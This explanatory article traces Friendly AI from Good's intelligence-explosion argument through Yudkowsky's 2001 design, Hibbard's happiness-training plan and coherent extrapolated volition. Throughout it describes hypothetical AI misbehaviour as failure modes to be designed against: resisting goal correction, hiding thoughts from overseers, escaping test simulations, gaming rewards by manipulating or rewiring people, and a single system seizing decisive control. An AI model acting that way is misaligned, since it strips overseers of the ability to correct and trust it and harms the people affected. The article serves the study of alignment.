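# Friendly AI and the argument that the first self-improving AI would gain a decisive advantage

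## What Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement mean

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence with goals that are good for humanity and that stay good as the system improves itself. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. From 2001 he and a small group of writers argued that somebody had to solve this design problem before anyone built an AI that could improve its own design. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the problem its main concern. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defines Friendly AI as AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The capital F marks a technical term. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, a Friendly AI need not be personable,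 fun or even sentient.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI's gains in ability help it, or its successor, improve faster. If this process ran fast and far enough, the first AI to start it might become far more capable than any rival, and its goals would then matter more than anyone else's. This is the argument for getting Friendly AI right the first time. It depends on several separate claims, some of which could be true and others false.

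### Good's argument

The worry behind Friendly AI is older than the term. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of the subject's history. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, suggested how machines could outstrip people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

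In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route more concretely. Engineers would first build a machine with no more latent intelligence than a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. The engineers would educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

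The most widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design one better than any its builders could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A flyingpenguin blog post, *Good 1964*, reprints the whole paragraph, including this condition, but later writers often end the quotation just before it.

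### The assumption inside it

Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine can design a better one, not how much better. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail, since a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%. If every generation gains 10%, the forty-ninth machine is over a hundred times as capable as the starting point, but if the gains keep halving, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above it. Each machine would still be smarter than its designer, as Good said, but there would be no intelligence explosion. John Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, makes the related point that a mind able to build its own equal may not be able to improve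 without limit.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the assumption as a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement an AI gets when it reinvests its gains in improving itself. He compares this to the multiplication factor *k* in nuclear physics, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to through fission. A reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Similarly, low returns on reinvested thinking give a "fizzle", returns slightly above break-even give steady growth like that of the world economy, and returns well above it give an explosion. The speed of growth also depends on how soon the returns arrive. Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor in Chicago had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. If the prompt neutrons,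 which are released immediately, had been enough to reach the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) sees no reason to expect high returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster.

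In the chip example, though, the doublings continued even as ideas got much harder to find, because the industry increased labor and money even faster. A self-improving AI would supply some of that labor itself. Thorstad answers that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, which is true, but the rate of discovery still depends on how many are looking. The open question is whether AI research labor can grow faster than the problems get harder. Chalmers adds that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he suggests a hundred at most. His positive evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. As Thorstad objects, this is a single observation from the very start of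 computing, when ideas were easier to find.

### The vocabulary of the debate

A *seed AI* is a program built to understand and rewrite its own design. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, describes a system that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by rewriting itself many times without human intervention. Such a system might first double the speed of its search routine, use the time saved to find a better way to test code, and then use the better tests to rewrite the search routine again.

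An *intelligence explosion* is a run of such improvements in which each gain brings the next one sooner, ending with AI far above human ability. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months, which counts as a moderate takeoff.

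A *local takeoff* is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. If ten laboratories are equally advanced in January and by December one of them has better AI than all the others combined, the takeoff was local. If all ten advance that much together, the takeoff is just as fast but not local. The economist Robin Hanson has modeled a future of this second kind, in which software copies of human brains do most of the work and the world economy doubles in a matter of months.

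A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a possible but doubtful example of such an advantage, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union was large.

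Lasting domination produces a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduces the term as neutral, so a democratic world republic could be a singleton, as could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thinks a decisive technological lead could plausibly create one, because whoever held the lead could stop others from catching up. A treaty could also create one without any party winning. Bostrom stresses the risk that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas if one state among many goes bad, its neighbors can overtake it or take in its refugees.

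*Goal stability* is the property that a system's goals survive changes to its own code, weights or successors. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate it with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to, because he judges the pill by his current values. They expect most AIs to protect their goals for the same reason, provided that the AI can correctly predict what a modification will do to it. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because a system may have to make a million changes to its code in sequence, and it could make a mistake in one of them even while trying to preserve its goals. The argument also applies to bad goals, since a would-be murderer has the same reason to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

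### The first-mover argument in five premises

With these terms the whole argument fits in a few lines.

1. AI can improve AI.
2. The improvement accelerates, each gain bringing the next one sooner.
3. The gain stays with one project; rivals cannot copy or match it in time.
4. That project can turn its lead into dominance over the world.
5. The system's goals persist through self-modification.

Therefore the goals of the first system to start the process decide the outcome for everyone.

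If AI can improve AI and the improvement accelerates, some system quickly goes from ordinary to far beyond human ability. If the gain stays with one project, only one such system exists at that point. If that system can then dominate all others, it becomes a singleton. If its goals also persist, its final goals are the ones it started with, when people could still choose them.

The derivation has a gap because it switches from a project that dominates to a system with goals. The two are equivalent only if the AI directs the project. If the owners keep control, their goals decide the outcome, and the danger is the familiar one of the wrong people holding power.

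Dominance also requires more than a high level of whatever capacity improves itself. Chalmers shows that the explosion argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. But explosive growth in programming ability will bring similar growth in the ability to take over the world only to the extent that the two are correlated, and he regards that as a separate substantive question for each capacity.

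People accept these premises in different combinations. According to the table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump by one project, and a decisive advantage for that project. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects the explosion without the jump or the advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expects an explosion and a decisive advantage without a sudden jump, so in his view a modest lead could be enough to gain that advantage.

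The evidence is divided in the same way. Measurements at Anthropic in 2026 test whether AI can improve AI, and growth models address whether that improvement would accelerate. Hanson's and Christiano's objections and the record of AI developers' leads bear on whether gains stay with one project. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue for dominance in their own versions of the argument. Research on provably safe self-modification and on what trained models pass to their successors bears on whether goals persist. The 2001 design for a Friendly AI and the 2004 proposal called coherent extrapolated volition take the argument's conclusion as their starting point and address what the first system should want.

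### A program that rewrites itself, and a company whose AI builds the next model

The early writers mostly pictured a single program editing its own source code. Present AI systems are poorly suited to that, because a large language model consists of billions of numerical weights set by training, and the code that runs them is short. To get a much better model, a company usually trains a new one with new data, new methods and a lot of compute, the computing power used for training and experiments.

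The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted. *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Anthropic describes an intermediate stage within the company. Claude writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people choose the problems and decide which results to trust, so the self-improving system is the company together with its AI.

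Much later disagreement comes from treating a program that improves itself and a company that uses AI to speed up its research as one process. A seed AI that needs only its own computer can reinvest each gain at once, while a company has to wait for training runs, chip deliveries and its own staff. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code, and expects that without people in the loop, the speed of progress would depend on the supply of compute and the pace of new efficiencies. Evidence that AI makes a company's researchers faster therefore supports the first premise, but doesn't show that a program could gain a large lead on its own over a weekend. A program can also keep its discoveries secret, whereas a company's competitors can learn from employees who change jobs and from the models it sells access to.

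The biggest change is in goal stability. A seed AI checks each edit against the goals it already has, as Gandhi does with the pill. A newly trained model gets its values from its own training, so its predecessor's goals matter only to the extent that the predecessor influenced that training. Good noticed this difference in 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

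## The 2001 design for a Friendly AI

An AI that protects its goals as Gandhi does will also protect any mistakes in them. Its programmers will almost certainly make some, and a seed AI may soon be able to stop them from correcting them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design an AI that would avoid this problem. The Singularity Institute published the nearly book-length document in June 2001.

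Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that works only while the AI is unintelligent or believes something false, and he assumed that nobody could control the AI by force. He spent fairly little effort listing what the AI should value. Most of the design concerns how an AI with partly wrong goals could arrive at the right ones, at first with its programmers' help and eventually without it. The AI has to keep the aim of finding the right goals as it modifies itself, though its stated goals can change.

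### One goal at the top

The design has a single *supergoal*, Friendliness, which the AI values for its own sake. Everything else it pursues is a *subgoal*, a step toward something else. The AI calculates a subgoal's value by multiplying the value of the outcome by the probability that the subgoal leads to it. In Yudkowsky's example, state A is worth 14.81 more than its absence, and event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI learns that E doesn't lead to A, E loses that value and the AI drops it. A subgoal is therefore only a belief about what leads to what, and new facts can correct it.

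Yudkowsky argues that subgoals should have no value of their own. Suppose the programmers want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself. If they made self-improvement a second supergoal with more weight than Friendliness, the AI would go on improving itself even when it could see that this harmed people. The programmers want self-improvement because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to pursue it for the same reason. He treats users' requests similarly. A commercial AI might be 98% confident that fulfilling requests leads to Friendliness, which leaves it room to discover exceptions, such as requests from Saddam Hussein.

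Self-modifying programs had already run into trouble with their goals. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb and gave each one a score for its worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat moved some of the code to an area that the rest of the program could not change. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not in the long term, because a seed AI eventually has to improve its goal system too.

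### A correction as evidence

Subgoals are easy to correct, but there is no higher goal to show that a supergoal is wrong. The Singularity Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose supergoal is to paint cars green. Suppose a programmer tells it that green was a mistake and the cars should be red. An AI with a fixed goal predicts that if it accepts the change, it will paint fewer cars green. That outcome is worse by its only standard, so it resists. It may understand that the programmer entered the goal wrongly, but this does not affect how many cars end up green. It will also resist any attempt to make its goals more flexible, for the same reason.

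Yudkowsky's remedy is *external reference semantics*. The AI treats its stated goal as a hypothesis about the right goal, and what the programmers tell it as evidence. An AI that aims at whatever its goal file contains can succeed by writing an easier goal into the file. An AI that aims at green cars won't do this, but it will resist having that goal corrected. An AI that aims at the right outcome, and treats "green cars" only as its best description of that outcome so far, has no reason to tamper with the description or to defend it.

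Yudkowsky illustrates the update with invented numbers, which also fit the paint shop example. The AI starts out 90% confident that green is right. Of 100,000 possible worlds, green is right in 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly objects to it in only nine of those. Green is wrong in the other 10,000, and she corrects the AI in 9,000 of those. An AI that hears the correction must therefore be in one of 9,009 worlds, and green is wrong in 9,000 of them. Its confidence that green is wrong rises from 10% to 99.9%, and it switches to red. The result depends mostly on how rare false corrections are. If she wrongly objected in 9,000 of the first 90,000 worlds, the same correction would leave the AI only 50% confident that green is wrong.

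The AI also has a reason to stay correctable before any correction arrives. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has a 90% chance of choosing the right goal if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so cutting off or deceiving them would make it more likely to fail at what it is trying to do.

This willingness has a limit. With these numbers, a correction multiplies the odds against green by 9,000, so it changes the AI's mind only if the odds in favor of green were below 9,000 to 1. An AI that was 99.99% confident in green would still think green slightly more likely to be right after the same correction from the same programmer. Uncertainty about goals makes an AI accept correction only while it trusts its programmers more than its own conclusions. That is harmless if the AI's confidence is justified, but the mechanism gives the least protection in the dangerous case,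 when the AI has become confident in a wrong goal.

The AI's trust in its programmers is also partly circular, because they told it to trust them. Yudkowsky answers that the AI can test their statements and see how often they are right. But if it catches them in a serious lie about its goals, nearly everything they taught it could become suspect at once.

He has a partial answer to misplaced confidence. He argues that a young AI should complain about human decisions that look wrong but still follow them, and should agree to safeguards that its later self cannot defeat. A young AI can work out that a future version that wants to hide its thoughts has more probably malfunctioned than found a good reason. It can therefore help its programmers build a recorder that writes its thoughts in readable form to storage it cannot alter. The recorder would catch the intention to hide something before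 any hiding began, provided that the intention showed up in the record and a human recognized it.

### Why the programmer chose red

So far the AI knows only that its programmers are good sources of information about the right goal. Yudkowsky also wanted it to learn what causes their judgments, and he called these causes *shapers*. Some shapers are moral principles, such as the equal standing of all people. Others are more basic, such as the expectation that any difference in treatment needs a reason. Most people would reject a proposal to give half weight to requests from people whose surnames start with P, because they see nothing in a surname that could justify it. An AI with only a list of approved goals would have no basis for rejecting the proposal unless the list mentioned surnames.

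In the paint shop, the programmer might choose red because she thinks customers should get the cars they want and believes they want red. Her principle is a shaper, and her belief about customers is a factual claim that could be false. If the sales records show that customers want blue, the AI can keep the principle, replace the belief and conclude that the cars should be blue. Yudkowsky intended this kind of repair, but it also lets the AI use the programmer's own principles to overrule the correction she has just made, and it will do so wrongly if it has misread her reasons. He expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless or right only by coincidence, and wanted it to have very little confidence in them and check its conclusions with people.

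Programmers cannot always state their reasons. If a programmer feels that a certain shade is a bad idea but isn't sure why, the AI records her judgment as an *anchor*, a goal or principle whose causes it does not fully know. The AI assumes there may be a good reason and looks for it. Even if she offers a reason that turns out to be false, her judgment keeps some weight.

Yudkowsky thought that tracing shapers back far enough would lead past any one programmer's personality to what nearly all humans share. His definition of Friendliness adds up this shared layer across the whole species. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out, because each person favors someone different, while altruistic preferences reinforce one another. He hoped that two quite different programmers could end up with identical AIs. The cancellation is plausible for selfishness, but it would not remove a bad preference that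 most people share. A wish to see wrongdoers suffer could add up just as kindness does, unless some deeper shaper counted against it.

### How the mistake got into the code

Under *causal validity semantics*, the AI treats its own code the same way, taking each line only as evidence of what its makers wanted. In Yudkowsky's example, writing a craving for ice cream into the source code should work no better than telling the AI that it ought to have one.

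When the programmer says that she entered "green" by mistake, this AI looks for the cause of the error. If she intended "red", something such as a slip of the finger or a software bug put the wrong word in the code. The AI changes the word to "red", just as a typist would correct the stray *q* in "frqendly". To teach the AI to distinguish such errors from what the programmer intended, Yudkowsky suggests that a programmer who types "You have been Fierndly" should correct the spelling and explain that the error came from the keyboard.

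This also covers mistakes in the design itself. If the way the AI weighs goals is flawed, or the idea of shapers is, the AI can ask what its makers were trying to achieve. In principle, they could even tell it that giving it causal validity semantics was a mistake, and it would rewrite itself accordingly.

The reasoning rests on a rule that no effect can be more valid than its cause. The AI's goals are valid because they came from people with valid goals. But people came from evolution, and evolution began with chemicals that had no goals, so applying the rule strictly would leave nothing valid. Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem, writing that he was "still slightly shaky on this part". He replied that if the rule eliminates every reason for action, it also eliminates the reason for applying it. He wanted the AI to judge each part of its philosophy using the whole, with a strong bias against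 circular arguments. An AI that checked its philosophy this way might still find no fault with it if the philosophy was consistently mistaken.

### Testing the AI's judgment

An AI's good behavior on problems its programmers foresaw is little evidence of how it will behave on problems they did not. Yudkowsky therefore proposed *wisdom tournaments*, in which the AI simulates a version of itself without some of its knowledge or safeguards and tests whether that version copes. The AI in the paint shop could test whether it would have refused the correction if it had still regarded its goal as certain. If so, it looks for a general rule that would have prevented the refusal and that it could plausibly have known at that stage.

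In the harshest tournaments, the simulated version receives false information, random faults and an instinct to kill. A hostile AI inside a simulation might try to escape, and Yudkowsky was not sure how to prevent this. His best idea was for the real AI to watch every thought of the simulated one. The safeguards would have two layers, one able to handle trouble twice as bad as expected and the other trouble ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the real AI should stop the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

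He shows how the parts fit together in four short dialogues about an AI that is told to love its mommy and daddy and decides to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. With a fixed goal, the AI ignores the programmer's protests. After a patch that makes the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system its real goal, it offers to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. With causal validity semantics, it accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. It stops to ask what the programmer meant only after several tournaments, because it has learned that a ten-second delay does very little harm compared with a mistake on that scale.

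### Hibbard's plan to train for happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a simpler plan in the same year. He wanted machines to have "unconditional love for all humans", in a passage Yudkowsky later quoted in *Magical Categories*. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behavior brings it more reward. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that designers should ensure safety through the AI's values and not through its reflective thought, where most of Yudkowsky's design operates.

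Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that such a system could produce smiles without the happiness they are meant to indicate. Early on, the smiles the AI sees come from people, so the training appears to work. Once the AI is powerful, it can make smiles in other ways and might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The programmers' frowns would come too late, because the vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh them.

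In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this was contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

In a second email, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from smiley faces, but asked whether it would put them in different categories. Suppose the training data labels three human smiles as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits this data perfectly, and so does a rule that also counts smiley faces. When the AI later meets a smiley face, nothing in the picture shows which rule the programmers had in mind, and more computing power doesn't help. He compared this to a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks but learned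 to detect cloudy days.

Hibbard had already changed his plan by then. Hibbard (2006) rejected his earlier idea of hard-wired recognition and preferred a 2004 design with two kinds of learning. One set of processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when those people agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded when people were happy. He also attached conditions, such as counting dead people as maximally unhappy so that the AI would have no motive to kill unhappy ones. Hibbard (2006) answered the point about categories by arguing that people broadly agree on what is human, and that an intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

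Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because an AI rewarded for agreement could manufacture it, for instance with tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard had a good case that a capable AI could learn what people mean by happiness. He later pointed out in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that people are good at learning what those close to them value, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do it too. But an AI can know what people value without being motivated by it. A system that pursues agreement will use any means of getting it that works, including means it knows its designers would hate.

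In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different flaw, that the AI could get more reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. Better recognition would not fix this flaw, because the AI measures satisfaction correctly but changes the people. The patched AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogue had offered to do much the same to its programmer. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot, and put forward a newer paper to replace all his earlier versions.

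### The missing algorithms

Hibbard's criticism of Yudkowsky's design has held up better than Hibbard's own plan. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) objected that the theory depends on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Hibbard also noted that only a superintelligence could know most human minds well enough to separate what people share from what is personal, so something else has to guide the AI until it becomes superintelligent. He expected wealthy companies and governments to guide it to serve their own interests, and he wanted public regulation to stop them.

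Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, was more worried about people who destroy the world by accident. He agreed that definitions were missing and called the document "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform.

The correction in the paint shop shows how far the design was from that standard. To update on the programmer's words, the AI needs to know how often she issues false corrections, and Yudkowsky said he had pulled similar figures out of a hat. The AI also has to infer her principles from what she says, and to tell a slip of the finger from a change of mind. Finally, it needs some test for judging its philosophy by that same philosophy. He describes what each step should achieve but gives no algorithm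 for any of them. They all seem to require an AI that already understands people about as well as people do.

Timing makes this worse, because Yudkowsky conceded that when a fast takeoff first became possible, the AI might still be too unintelligent to use shapers, the part of the design meant to catch the programmers' moral errors. His fallback, which the Alignment Forum summarizes, was a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to hold off while they catch up, but this works only if the AI is already Friendly enough to agree.

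By 2006 Yudkowsky had abandoned the design and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". When Hibbard supposed that he must still stand by some of it, Yudkowsky replied that he could not think of a positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except possibly a section on the value of information, which he described as a standard result. That result explains why an uncertain AI benefits from asking before it acts. He also thought that some of his criticisms of other methods still held. His next proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, appeared in 2004. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that the new proposal no longer relied on the undefined terms, but he found new problems in it.

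## Coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 proposal for what the AI should want

The 2001 design relied on the AI to find the right goals in human minds but did not define exactly what it should look for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act only where those improved wishes agree.

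CEV is a goal, and the essay does not explain how to build an AI that has it. Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. He thought that keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing a good goal, the problem CEV addresses, was harder. The hardest was specifying any goal at all that an AI could pursue without accidentally wiping out the human species, as an AI trained to make people smile might do. Until someone solved that problem, he wrote, the designer's wishes would be irrelevant to the outcome.

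### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but wouldn't help him get the diamond.

*Extrapolation* is the step from the decision to the volition. The AI starts with a model of Fred's mind, changes the model and predicts what the changed Fred would choose. The changed Fred knows more, which is enough to make him choose box B. He also thinks faster and better, so he may see an easier way to get something he already wants.

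The changed Fred is also more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Finally, the changed Fred has "grown up farther together" with other people. People form their values partly through each other, so the AI has to predict how they would influence one another as well as how each would think alone.

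The further the AI moves from the real Fred, the weaker its claim to be acting on his wishes. Yudkowsky used three measures of this, which he called ad hoc:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI may be able to say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the present Fred. It is short for the diamond, because he would agree at once. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

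Yudkowsky did not want people to treat each other this way. In his view, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions.

### Acting where wishes agree

*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because the strength of a preference counts. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

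The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and distance and spread weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

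These rules could be wrong, so he proposed CEV only as an *initial dynamic*, the procedure the AI starts with. The AI would use it to work out what procedure people would want the AI to follow. The answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution or no AI at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down. He then saw a problem with his rules about agreement. If every change needs a broad compromise, people can hardly ever remove that requirement. He left both the rules and this objection in the essay, which he said had taken two days to become obsolete.

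### Why the makers should not choose

An indirect procedure like CEV makes sense mainly if a single AI determines the future. If the first self-improving AI gains a decisive advantage and keeps its goals, its makers choose for everyone, indefinitely. By contrast, a badly chosen goal in one AI would do limited damage if many similarly powerful AIs had different owners, so its makers could aim for something simpler. CEV also requires a decisive advantage, because an AI with strong rivals could not reliably carry out humanity's wishes even if it knew them.

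Yudkowsky would not let the AI's makers choose its values, mainly because they may be wrong about morality. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out his later views, discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have committed the future to the pursuit of glorious death in battle. People today may accept something as bad as slavery without realizing it is wrong, and an AI that followed a fixed list of their principles would preserve it.

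A list also leaves things out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served only ten of them might keep people safe but take away their liberty. An AI following CEV would look for objections people would predictably raise later and act on them now.

Yudkowsky also thought that programmers had no right to a larger say than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Although he could not persuade them to adopt his values or be persuaded by them to implement the Qur'an, both sides might still agree that each should extrapolate the volition of all humanity, each expecting the result to vindicate its own views. Since he would advise them to do this, he concluded that he should do it too.

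An agreement like this would also remove a motive to fight over control of the AI. Arbital compares it to two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure in between, but they could agree on an AI that weighs the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because two people's extrapolated wishes might differ, while the electron has only one mass. Arbital concedes this, but replies that before anyone has computed the answers, neither person can give outsiders a good reason to favor one of them over everyone else.

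Yudkowsky's last reason was that humanity should remain in charge of its own future. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could govern by voting directly.

### Whether the wishes would agree

Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct. Others come from poor reasoning, or from impulses that people wish they didn't have. Yudkowsky also extended his 2001 argument about selfishness to hatred. He expected people's hatreds to cancel out and their goodwill to add up.

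The argument about goodwill is weaker than it looks, because goodwill can itself make people's wishes conflict. Two missionaries of rival religions may both love everyone and therefore both want to save the world by converting it. Extrapolation could also make agreement less likely. One participant in the forum discussion *CEV* argues that the people we wish we were differ greatly from one another, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". The discussion also contains a proposal to find humanity's common wishes first and then extrapolate those.

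Yudkowsky replied that where people's wishes conflict, the AI should leave matters alone rather than force an answer. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but it should not choose their pizza toppings, because they would disagree. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers should suspect that their definition of volition was wrong. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts at a definition, because with many more they could pick a result they liked.

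This is a good defense of a modest CEV that prevents disasters, but it gives little reason to expect agreement on anything more ambitious. Shutting down when there is no agreement is also risky, because if the first-mover argument is right, another project may soon start an AI with a worse goal.

### Whose wishes count

CEV extrapolates the volition of everyone alive, and Yudkowsky worried that most people might remain selfish however far the AI extrapolated. Suppose 80% of people would, on reflection, let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The 80% would lose nothing under this rule, so it would pass. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure.

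He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it by adding a bill of rights. He thought programmers who write in their favorite rights impose their values on everyone, and he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He suggested a possible safeguard called a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and give them a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else's. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This check could stop a cruel majority, but it would give the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

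An AI could instead extrapolate each person separately and give them their own wish. Yudkowsky objected that this would be irreversible, because an AI that began with a collective procedure could switch to an individual one, but one that began with an individual procedure could not switch to a collective one. He was also unsure what it would do to infants, since a six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human.

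Arbital defends counting only living humans as a simple line that most people could accept. The dead and animals cannot protest their exclusion, and the AI would still protect animals if enough people strongly wanted that on reflection. But a commenter on the entry notes that others could argue for counting everyone who ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to start the fight that CEV is intended to avoid. The commenter adds that a much richer future might satisfy those who want only a happy, normal life, but many people also care what happens in the rest of the world, and those preferences conflict.

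The method of combining wishes matters as much as the choice of people. One method is Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which the parties bargain and can use their influence on whatever they care about most. In the model's original form, if the parties fail to agree, a random one becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg observed that this fallback gives enormous power to anyone who strongly wants others to suffer.

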